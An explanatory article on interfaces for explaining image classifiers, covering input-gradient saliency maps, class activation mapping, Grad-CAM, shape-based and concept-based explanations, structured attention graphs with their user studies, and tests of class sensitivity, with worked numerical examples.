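# Interfaces for explaining image classifiers: per-class saliency maps and explanations of hidden layers

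## Image classifiers, hidden layers and how a saliency map is made

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A person reading the millions of numbers inside a trained network would find no obvious reason for any particular answer, so researchers have built displays meant to show why a photograph received its label. The best known is the saliency map, a heatmap over the photograph that is bright where the image counted most towards one chosen category. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls heatmaps the most common way of marking the regions that matter.

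In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) argued that saliency maps are a poor interface because they explain a classification in terms of pixels, show one class at a time and don't let users examine individual points more closely. They proposed displays built on the network's hidden layers. To judge their argument, readers need to know what a classifier computes and how a saliency map is made from it.

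### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the classifier as numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The categories usually come from a yearly contest that began in 2010 and uses photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked 1,000 categories so that none contains another, collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and gave each photograph a single correct label, even if it shows both a dog and a cat. Some of the categories are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

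Olah and colleagues worked with GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which won the contest in 2014. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) report in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* that when the predictions of seven copies were combined, the correct label was missing from the top five guesses for 6.67% of the test images. For a single copy given one crop of each image, the figure was about 10%. The network is old technology now, but Olah and colleagues chose it because its units seemed unusually meaningful to people, which makes it a favourable case for the displays they wanted to demonstrate.

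The hidden layers sit between the pixels and the answer, and each turns one block of numbers into another. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which means that a layer consists of small feature detectors, each applied at every position of the image. A detector multiplies the numbers in a small window by weights fixed during training and adds up the products. If the total is negative, the layer replaces it with zero, a step called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The result is the detector's activation at that position, which measures how strongly its pattern is present there. A detector's activations across all positions make up one channel. Training adjusts the weights to get the final labels right as often as possible, and nobody chooses which pattern each channel detects. People attach names such as "floppy ear" to channels afterwards.

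A layer's output for one image can be arranged as a three-dimensional block by stacking its channels behind one another, so that height and width give position and depth gives the channel. Olah and colleagues picture this block as a cube in which each cell is one activation. The sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues, who built most of the network from a module they called "Inception".

| Stage of GoogLeNet | Positions | Channels | Numbers in all |
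|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 colours | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Inception 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 |
| Inception 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| Inception 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Average pooling | 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Class scores | none | none | 1,000 |

Further down the table, the grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows. Channels in the early layers detect edges, while those in later layers detect more elaborate shapes and parts of objects. Each grid cell still corresponds to a place in the photograph, so one can check what the network detected in, say, the upper left corner. Average pooling removes this position information by replacing each of the 1,024 grids with its mean.

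From those 1,024 means the last layer computes one weighted sum per class. This is the class score, or logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. A function called softmax then turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 10 and 5 give the leading class a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of 5 and 0. A class's probability can therefore rise because its own score went up or because its rivals' scores went down, which makes it harder to explain that class alone. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, adds that when the network is nearly certain, small changes to the image hardly move the probability, so methods that depend on such changes get little information from them. The methods below all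 start from the score.

Some current classifiers are not convolutional. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and treats them the way a language model treats words. Every layer combines information from all the patches, whereas a convolutional detector takes input only from a small window.

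### Two different questions about a network

Research on explaining image classifiers addresses two separate questions, and the names for this work have been confusing. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "feature visualization" for work on what a network, or some part of it such as a single unit, responds to. It uses "attribution" for work on which part of an example, such as a photograph, is responsible for the network's response.

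Feature visualization in their sense needs no photograph. The researcher starts from random noise, picks a unit, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation until the noise becomes a picture of what activates it. Attribution, as a saliency map presents it, always concerns a given photograph and a given output. A visualization of a floppy-ear detector does not show whether ears affected the output for a particular photograph. Viewers also cannot tell from a bright patch on a saliency map what the network detected there.

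The two were nevertheless developed together. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began with a blank image and changed its pixels to raise the score of one class, with a penalty to keep the pixel values small. The resulting synthetic images show several aspects of a class, such as a dog breed, at once. This method uses the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels, which they then also computed for real photographs.

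### The input gradient

Their reasoning starts from a much simpler classifier. Suppose the class score were just a weighted sum of the pixel values in the image $I$, plus a constant:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

The size of a pixel's weight would then indicate how much that pixel matters to the class. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, in the way a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve:

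$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient. Each of its entries gives the rate at which the class score changes when one colour value of one pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust a network's weights in training, supplies all the entries in one pass from the score back to the image. Here the weights stay as they are and the researcher reads off the derivatives at the pixels. Since every pixel has three of them, one per colour, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest and ignored its sign:

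$$M_c(i,j) = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| w(i,j,\text{colour}) \right|$$

This method requires no retraining and no labels beyond those the classifier already had, and it takes about as long as one training step on one image.

To test whether the maps highlighted the right objects, Simonyan and colleagues entered them in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet contest, where a program must name the object and draw a box around it. The brightest pixels often covered only the most distinctive part of an object, so the team used colour to extend each bright region before drawing the box. With five guesses allowed, the method failed on 46.4% of test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but it was trained with full supervision for the task, while the gradient maps came from a classifier trained only on labels.

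This reasoning has a problem even in the simple case meant to motivate it. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out that if the classifier is a weighted sum, its gradient equals $w_c$ for every photograph, so a dog, a cat and a blank wall would all get the same map. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed to the score.

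Multiplying each weight by the pixel's value fixes this for the weighted sum, because the products add up to the score, apart from the constant. Grabska-Barwińska shows the difference on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Its gradients are ten fixed templates, one per digit, while the products depend on the image. For example, nearly all the pixels of a handwritten 3 count in favour of the class "3", while most pixels of a 6 count against the class "1". She reserves the term "attribution map" for maps that show whether each pixel counts for or against a class, and "saliency map" for those that show only importance.

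In a deep network the gradient changes with the photograph, so the problem is smaller. Fong and Vedaldi argue that it remains and may explain why gradient maps look diffuse, with strong responses in parts of the photograph that seem unrelated to the class.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took their map from the last grid of hidden activations instead of from the pixels. Their method, class activation mapping or CAM, relies on a network that ends as GoogLeNet does, with nothing but pooling and a weighted sum between that grid and the class scores. Let $A_k(x,y)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ the weight of that channel for class $c$. The class score is then

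$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y)$$

and the map is the inner sum on the right:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y)$$

All that has happened is a change in the order of addition. The network adds up each channel over all positions and then weighs the channels; the map weighs the channels at each position first. So the values of the map add up exactly to the class score. (Zhou and colleagues set the constant term to zero and write the pooling as a sum. Taking a mean instead rescales the whole map and leaves its pattern alone.)

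This example shows the arithmetic on an invented layer with four positions and three channels. The channels respond to floppy ears, golden fur and stripes. Positions P1 and P2 fall on a dog, P3 on a cat and P4 on empty background. The classifier has three classes, and the channel weights, in that order, are 1, 3 and 0 for Labrador; 2, 0 and 0 for beagle; and 0, 0 and 2 for tiger cat.

| Position | Floppy ear | Golden fur | Stripes | Labrador map |
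|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 |
| P2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| P4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

The channel totals give the class scores. Labrador gets 1 × 3 + 3 × 1.5 = 7.5, while beagle and tiger cat each get 2 × 3 = 6, so the classifier chooses Labrador. On the Labrador map, P1 accounts for two thirds of the score and P2 for the remaining third. P3 has the strongest single activation in the layer but is dark on the map because stripes have no weight for this class. A class activation map shows activations weighted for one class, so it can look very different from a map of the layer's raw activations.

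A real network requires one more step, enlarging the small grid to the size of the photograph and laying it on top. The grid's coarseness affects how well the map locates objects. GoogLeNet's last grid has only 7 × 7 cells, and Zhou and colleagues got better boxes after removing some of the later layers to end on a 14 × 14 grid, adding a new layer of 1,024 units and retraining. Localisation error with five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for gradient maps on GoogLeNet. But the altered network classified images less accurately, with its first guess wrong on 35.0% of them instead of 31.9%.

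### Grad-CAM

Many networks do not end in pooling and a single weighted sum. The popular VGG networks, for example, have several more layers between the last grid and the scores, so no single weight connects a channel to a class. Getting such weights requires rebuilding and retraining the network, and the map then explains the rebuilt network rather than the original.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients to fill in the missing weights. The user picks a class and a convolutional layer, normally the last. Backpropagation from the class score, stopped at that layer, gives a derivative for every activation. Averaging the derivatives of one channel over all $Z$ positions yields that channel's weight:

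$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

$$L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(x,y) \right)$$

In the invented layer, raising a floppy-ear activation by 1 at any position raises the Labrador score by 1. Raising a golden-fur activation by 1 raises the score by 3, and raising a stripes activation has no effect. The averages over all positions are therefore 1, 3 and 0. These are the weights the classifier uses, so the map is again 5, 2.5, 0 and 0. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM reduces to CAM, apart from a possible constant factor, on any network with the architecture that CAM requires.

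On other networks the averaging is a simplification, because the same channel may matter more in the middle of the picture than at its edge, and a single weight per channel cannot represent that. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives first, so the variation within a channel comes only from the activations. Grabska-Barwińska multiplies each activation by the derivative at the same position, which preserves the difference.

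Selvaraju and colleagues also chose to end with a ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class. They reasoned that places with negative values probably belong to other categories. Without the ReLU, maps sometimes spread beyond the chosen class and localised it less well.

On a VGG network with 16 layers, boxes from Grad-CAM failed for 56.5% of images with one guess, against 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the input gradient. With five guesses, CAM was slightly ahead, at 45.1% to Grad-CAM's 46.4%. The two are about equal on this test, but Grad-CAM works without changes to the network. It also works on outputs other than class scores, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question about an image. Box scores are an indirect test of a map because they measure whether the bright area falls on the object. A classifier that recognised boats by the surrounding water would do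 badly even if its map were perfectly accurate.

Perturbation methods are closer to experiments because they hide or blur parts of the image, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of the image, Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest blur that made the score collapse, and *RISE* (2018) used random masks. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that covering patches produced maps very similar to Grad-CAM's but took several orders of magnitude more computation. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one photograph.

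These maps are still in use largely because they take little compute. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends gradient and activation maps for rapid inspection and debugging because they need only a few backward passes. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the CAM family, covers its extension to vision transformers and notes that the field still has no standard way of evaluating the maps. In a typical application, *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to the final convolutional stage of a standard network for one correctly classified leaf, and presents the result only as an illustration.

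### Back onto the photograph

CAM and Grad-CAM both compute a coarse map from a hidden layer and then enlarge it to the size of the image. If a 14 × 14 map is enlarged to cover a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each value covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. The smooth contours in the finished picture come from interpolation between these values, not from finer detail that the classifier computed.

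Summing over channels loses more information. At P1 in the invented layer, the value of 5 came partly from a floppy ear and partly from golden fur, but the heatmap keeps only the 5 and its position. Olah and colleagues criticise CAM in particular for this. Its computation passes through detectors for things like ears and fur, which a person could recognise, but the user sees only a coloured patch on the dog's head.

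## What a heatmap for one class leaves out

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues doubt that pixels are the right unit of explanation because a pixel's meaning depends heavily on other pixels, is not robust to simple changes in brightness or contrast, and is far removed from high-level concepts such as "Labrador retriever". They also object to the map as an interface. A map for "Labrador" alone doesn't indicate how close "beagle" came, and users cannot select a point on it to find out what produced its colour. They add that saliency maps do not deal explicitly with hidden layers, which has made it hard to explore what else such a display could offer.

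These are arguments about design, and the article does not test them experimentally. Simple arithmetic is enough to check the argument about pixels. Other researchers have since built displays that use larger units or let users explore further, and have tested them with people.

### Why a pixel makes a poor unit

A mid-grey pixel could belong to a shadow on snow or to a highlight on coal, and only the surrounding pixels settle which. An edge, for instance, is a difference between neighbouring pixels. Take the smallest possible edge detector, which subtracts the left pixel of a pair from the right one, and suppose that its output is the entire class score:

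$$S = x_{\text{right}} - x_{\text{left}}$$

A linear classifier can detect an edge by subtracting the left pixel's value from the right pixel's. If the left pixel is 40 and the right is 100, the score is 60. Multiplying each value by its gradient splits this score exactly, into −40 for the left pixel and +100 for the right. If the whole photograph is brightened by 50, the values become 90 and 150 and the contributions become −90 and +150, although the edge and the score are unchanged. A plain gradient map stays at −1 and +1, but it would do so for any image, even one with no edge. The score depends on the difference between the two pixels, which is not a property of either pixel alone.

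Something similar happens in a real network. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) studied a photograph that ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, classified as "ladybug". They found a small set of pixels that still produced "ladybug" when they masked everything else. When they uncovered a few more pixels (the paper gives the number once as 10 and once as 20), the answer changed to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the answer was "ladybug" again. So the effect of the extra pixels depends on what else is visible. Some of this instability may come from the masking, since the network was not trained on masked images.

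The objection is weaker against Grad-CAM, because each of its grid cells covers hundreds of pixels and the brightness of any one pixel matters little. But a grid cell is also an arbitrary unit, since its borders don't depend on what is in the picture.

### Shapes instead of pixels

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) replaces pixels with regions that follow the contours in the image. To find them, the program picks a grey level and separates the pixels that are at least that bright from the darker ones. It then fills the holes in each connected patch of either kind, and each filled patch is a shape. The program repeats this for every grey level. Any two of the resulting shapes are either nested, like a pupil inside an eye, or completely separate, so they form a hierarchy called the Tree of Shapes. If the photograph is brightened evenly, the same shapes appear at higher grey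 levels, so these shapes do not have the problem of the edge detector above.

The program then drops shapes that overlap too much with ones it has already kept. It labels each remaining shape with a size, on an eight-step scale from less than 1% of the image to more than half, and a geometric name (elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex). A small neural network trained on about 5,000 computer-drawn shapes chooses the name.

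Next comes the contribution of each shape to the class score. One could paint over a shape in grey and see how far the score falls, but the fall depends on which other shapes are visible. MorphoSHAP therefore uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the shapes are the players and the class score is the payoff. If $M$ is the number of shapes and $v(S)$ the score when only the shapes in the set $S$ are visible, the contribution of shape $i$ is

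$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A shape's value is the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every possible order of uncovering the shapes. Suppose a road sign has a disc and a pole. The score is 1 with both hidden, 3 with only the disc visible, 2 with only the pole visible, and 6 with both visible. The disc adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3. The pole adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The two values add up to the whole rise from 1 to 6. With dozens of shapes there are far too many combinations to try, so the program samples 1,024 and estimates the values from those.

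The user sees a heatmap, a bar chart with entries such as "S6, elongated, +0.41", and a sentence generated from a template, for instance that a large complex structure and a medium rectangular one mainly support the prediction. Because "small circle" means the same thing in every photograph, one can also add up the results over a whole class, which is not possible with pixels.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the display on 43 people with photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. In the first task, participants saw a heatmap and a version of the photograph that showed only its most important region, and chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". For every method, the region shown was no larger than MorphoSHAP's top shape. People named the object correctly 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other methods based on Shapley values.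 In the second task, participants saw the full photograph with all four heatmaps and picked the clearest and most accurate explanation. They picked MorphoSHAP 60.1% of the time and Grad-CAM 15.2%.

People much preferred the shapes to Grad-CAM but did slightly worse with them. Neither task measured whether they understood the classifier. Someone could recognise a dog in the visible region even if the network had relied on the grass. The study also compared only heatmaps, so it did not test the shape names, which are the real novelty. Those names are not very reliable on photographs. On 493 German traffic signs, whose shapes are set by law, the program found and correctly named the shape 74% of the time. The results for whole classes seem even less reliable. The appendix text reports that rectangles led for 46.2% of street signs, but the accompanying table gives 10%. Prabhakaran and colleagues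 acknowledge that the method may work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture, as it might when telling dog breeds apart by their fur.

### Where but not what

Even a heatmap that marks better regions doesn't explain what those regions have to do with the class. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet50 classified as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the areas that counted towards this answer, but not how they relate to shovels. The paper's method breaks hidden activity down into a few recurring concepts, and the two most influential ones looked to Fel and colleagues like "dirt" and "ski pants". Photographs of shovels often contain dirt, and people who clear snow from a driveway often wear ski pants. The training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers, so the network treated them as ski pants.

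Fel and colleagues write that heatmaps show which parts of an image a model relies on, but not what it detects there. A geometric label would not have helped much in this case, because "elongated" describes both a trouser leg and a shovel handle. Their own explanation is still an interpretation. People chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants" after looking at image crops that activate each concept, and the authors write only that the method "suggests" this explanation.

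Sometimes the location of the evidence is enough to identify an error. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a network that a team at Oregon State University trained on more than 10,000 images to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap highlighted only the general area of the chest, but a finer heatmap from the team's own method, iGOS++, sometimes highlighted printed characters on the image. The researchers confirmed that the network could diagnose some patients from the characters alone, and it generalised much better after they removed the characters from the data. The location was enough here because printed characters should not affect a diagnosis, whatever the network detected in them. The example also supports using near-pixel resolution when the cause of an error is small.

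In the astronaut image, unlike the X-ray, the marked areas contain several things that could plausibly have affected the classification. A user would want to pick one and examine it further.

### Regions that are enough on their own

Olah and colleagues built this kind of drill-down for hidden layers, in which a user could click on a channel and see which channels in earlier layers had contributed to it. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, used regions of the image instead. Their display, the structured attention graph, shows the user what the classifier would do if only some of those regions were visible.

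A single heatmap can hide that a classifier has several ways to reach the same answer. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions each produced a confident "goldfinch" when the rest of the image was hidden. A heatmap has to merge such regions into one picture or leave some of them out, so the viewer doesn't learn that any one of them would have been enough.

Shitole and colleagues call such a region a minimal sufficient explanation. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ for the full image $x$, and $f_c(N)$ the probability when only region $N$ is visible. The region is sufficient if

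$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x)$$

and minimal if no smaller region inside it also reaches that threshold. For a photograph that the network classifies as "goldfinch" with 80% confidence, the region has to reach 72% on its own.

Checking every set of pixels is impossible, so they divided each image into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, the resolution of Grad-CAM's map. Even 49 patches allow about 563 trillion combinations. A beam search tries only the promising ones:

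1. An existing heatmap method ranks the patches, and the search starts from the few highest-ranked ones, each as a region of its own. The number of regions it keeps is the beam width, which in their tests ranged from 3 to 15.
2. For each region, the search forms 15 candidates by adding one of the 15 highest-ranked patches that the region does not yet contain.
3. The classifier scores every candidate with the rest of the image hidden. With a beam width of 3, that means 45 runs per round.
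4. The search keeps the best-scoring candidates and repeats the process until regions pass the 90% threshold.

Shitole and colleagues ran the search with a VGG network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For about 80% of the images, it found a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, a fifth of the image. They also tried choosing the 10 patches by Grad-CAM or by I-GOS, an earlier heatmap method from the same group. Heatmaps rank patches individually instead of testing them in combination as the search does, and the patches chosen this way were sufficient for only about half of the images.

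The search still takes its starting points and candidates from a heatmap, so it can miss a sufficient region that the heatmap ranks low. Shitole and colleagues suspect that this dependence caused some of the differences they found between VGG and ResNet.

### How many explanations an image has

The paper's main result is that, with a beam width of 15, an image has an average of 1.87 explanations if they may not overlap and 4.51 if they may share one patch. The paper also reports how many images had one region, two regions and so on, and these counts give a different impression.

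| Overlap allowed | 1 region | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.87 |
| One patch | 59% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 4.51 |

These figures are inconsistent. The images listed in the first row contribute only about 1.2 to the mean. For the mean to reach 1.87, the remaining 3% would need about 23 separate regions each, on a grid of 49 patches. The paper also gives two as the most common number in this setting, although 79% of the images had one. The percentages seem more reliable, because *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a later paper by the same team, reports that about 30% of 5,000 images have more than one explanation when one shared patch is allowed. This supports a weaker version of the original claim, that a single heatmap leaves out alternatives for a large minority of photographs. Most photographs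 have just one sufficient region by this definition.

The number of regions also depends on the network. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024) repeated the search on 13 networks without limiting the overlap between regions. They found about 7 regions per image for the older VGG19 and ResNet50, and up to 12.6 for some newer models.

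The result also depends on what replaces the hidden patches. Shitole and colleagues painted them black, and when they used a blurred copy of the image instead, small regions were enough for more photographs. They suspect that black patches create false edges that disturb the classifier. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a more recent method that searches for the smallest sufficient set of pixels. Changing the fill from grey to blur raised the average probability of the chosen class from 0.68 to 0.93 over ten test images. However, a blurred background still contains some information about the scene, so a region that is enough with blur may not be sufficient on its own.

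Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object to the definition. The 90% threshold is relative to the original confidence, so it means little when that confidence is low. If a network labels an image "goldfinch" with 30% confidence, a region that gets 27% for goldfinch passes, even if the network now gives a different bird 60%. They instead require the region alone to produce the same top class as the full image. They also complain that the graph method accepts thousands of explanations for one image. That objection is less fair, because Jiang and colleagues got counts in the thousands with a looser threshold, which included every subset that kept at least half of the original confidence.

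A weakness of the stricter rule is that a set of pixels can preserve the label but almost none of the confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a ResNet50 classified a photograph as "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but the smallest set of pixels it still classified as "washbasin" reached only 0.04. The size of these sets also depends on the model. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 classifiers in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* and found that the smallest sufficient sets covered, on average, from about 5% to 25% of the image, depending on the classifier.

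Looking for a second explanation can expose errors that the first does not show. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet50 labelled "racket". Two of the regions they found to be sufficient for this label contained part of the racket. A third showed part of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence in the label was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either piece of racket (about 0.23). A user who saw only the first region would have thought that the network recognises rackets properly.

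### Building and reading the graph

Shitole and colleagues pick three regions that overlap as little as possible and place them at the top of the graph, because showing every region the search finds would overwhelm users. Below each region, the program draws every version of it with one patch missing, connects them with arrows, and records the classifier's confidence in each. It keeps removing patches one at a time, and stops following a branch when the confidence drops below 40%. Finding the regions and drawing the graph took 20 to 38 seconds per image, depending on the beam width, compared with under 4 seconds for Grad-CAM.

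The user reads the graph from the top down. One photograph in the paper shows a seashore that a VGG network mistook for a "shopping cart". The region at the top of the graph contains a coastal fence, which resembles the wire of a cart, and the fence's reflection. Together they give "shopping cart" a confidence of more than 83%. One step down, the fence alone gives 52%. The reflection alone is not enough for "shopping cart". A heatmap could have marked both places as important, but it could not have shown that the fence provides most of the evidence and the reflection strengthens it.

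Shitole and colleagues compare the graph to a logical formula, in which the patches within a region are joined by "and" and the regions by "or". This assumes that uncovering more of the image never lowers the confidence. They call the assumption reasonable, but the ladybug-to-newt example contradicts it, as do some of the group's later results. Jiang and colleagues show that small regions of a harvester photograph can give the correct class up to 135% of the full image's confidence. The confidences printed in the graph are still correct because they come from running the classifier, but the formula only roughly summarizes them and cannot reliably predict the confidence for a combination of patches that the graph does not contain.

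The comparison with "and" and "or" also suits some networks better than others. According to Jiang and colleagues, older convolutional networks tend to reach a confident answer from any one of several small groups of patches, while many transformers add up evidence from more of the image, so removing a patch lowers their confidence only a little. The graph can therefore be much larger for a transformer. VGG19 had on average about 48 subsets per sufficient region that kept at least half of the original confidence, and the transformer Swin-T had more than 800. The display is already demanding for VGG19 and would need much heavier pruning to work for a model like Swin-T.

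### Whether the graph helped people

To test the display, Shitole and colleagues recruited 60 engineering students at their university and randomly assigned each to use the graph, Grad-CAM or I-GOS. For each of ten photographs, participants saw two copies with different parts covered and had to predict which one the classifier would assign to the original class with more confidence. They answered first without an explanation and then again with one. Participants in the graph group could also click on either copy to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it.

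| Explanation | Correct answers out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would give 5, so the heatmaps were almost useless for this task. According to the team's later account, average accuracy was 57% without an explanation, and both heatmaps lowered it slightly, perhaps because they drew attention to a single region. The graph also helped participants judge their own answers. Those who saw it were less confident when they were wrong, while those who saw heatmaps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

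Shitole and colleagues then recruited another 40 people to test which part of the display made the difference. Half saw the graph but couldn't click on it, and the other half could click but saw only the regions at the top, without the smaller versions below. Both groups scored significantly lower than people who had used the full display, though the group that saw the graph without clicking still scored higher than people who had used either heatmap.

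*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that an early version without highlighting on click did not improve people's performance, even though they spent 140% more time on the task than with no explanation. They spent much of that time matching the patches in the question with the patches in the graph. With the highlighting, accuracy rose from 66% to 86% and response times fell by 30%. Since people scored 57% with no explanation, most of the improvement came with the highlighting. That improvement may partly reflect help with looking things up, and the heatmap groups had no comparable tool.

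The question also suited the graph. Participants had to predict how the classifier would respond to a partly covered image, and the graph consists of such images with the classifier's responses printed next to them, while a heatmap has no such numbers. The result shows that people can use this information when they have it, which couldn't be assumed, since the early version failed. It doesn't show that they understood the classifier better in other ways, such as being able to predict its answer for a new photograph.

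The study used only ten photographs, and they also favoured the graph. The team later described the study as one on images with several explanations, which make up about 30% of ImageNet by its count. For other images, a heatmap leaves out fewer alternatives, so the graph's advantage would probably be smaller. The participants were students between 18 and 30 who were used to technical diagrams, and even they needed about 70% more time with the graph than with a heatmap. That may be acceptable for someone investigating a single error, such as the seashore classified as a shopping cart, but the extra time would add up for anyone checking hundreds of images.

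## Comparing classes on the same image

Someone investigating an error, such as the seashore that a network classified as a shopping cart, usually wants to know why the network preferred that class to the right one. Saliency maps and structured attention graphs do not show this, because each covers one class at a time. Drawing a second map for the right class and comparing the two can also fail, as the invented layer with the Labrador shows.

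### Different evidence, same picture

In that layer, positions P1 and P2 lie on a dog, P3 on a cat and P4 on empty background. The class activation maps for the three classes are as follows.

| Position | Labrador | Beagle | Tiger cat | Labrador minus beagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| P2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| P4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |

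Programs usually scale a heatmap's colours to its own highest value, so viewers see relative values rather than absolute ones. The Labrador map, the beagle map and the difference between them would therefore look the same, with P1 at full brightness and P2 at half.

These maps are all correct, since each adds up to the score (or difference in scores) it represents. But the two classes rely on different channels. The beagle score comes entirely from floppy ears, while the Labrador score consists of 3 points from ears and 4.5 from golden fur. The ears therefore favour beagle by 3 points and the fur favours Labrador by 4.5, so Labrador scores 1.5 points higher. The maps don't show this because ears and fur are active at the same positions and in the same proportions. Splitting the scores by channel instead of by position would show it.

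Saliency maps for two classes on the same image can look alike for two reasons. The method may respond to whatever is prominent in the photograph, regardless of the class, or it may work correctly on a network that takes its evidence for both classes from the same place. A method's class sensitivity is how much its map changes when the user asks about a different class. Tests of class sensitivity measure how similar the maps are, but they don't always show which of the two reasons applies.

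### How similar real maps are

The easiest comparison is between the network's most likely class and its least likely class, which is almost certainly not in the picture. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, made this comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16. In one of their examples, the network misclassified a fence as a Cardigan Welsh corgi, and its least likely class was "black widow spider". They calculated the rank correlation between the two classes' saliency maps, which is 1 if both maps rank the positions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

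Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back to the image, had correlations close to 1 at every layer. Its map for the corgi would look much like its map for the spider, so the map depends more on the photograph than on the class. Grad-CAM and other methods that add up contributions over the channels had negative correlations, so the places that contributed most to the most likely class tended to contribute least to the least likely one.

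Rebuffi and colleagues consider zero ideal, because a map for an absent class should be uninformative. That standard seems too strict. If a corgi's ears lower the score for "spider", a correct "spider" map should show it, and will then be roughly the opposite of the "corgi" map. Rebuffi and colleagues themselves explain the negative values by saying the network has learned opposing relationships between such classes.

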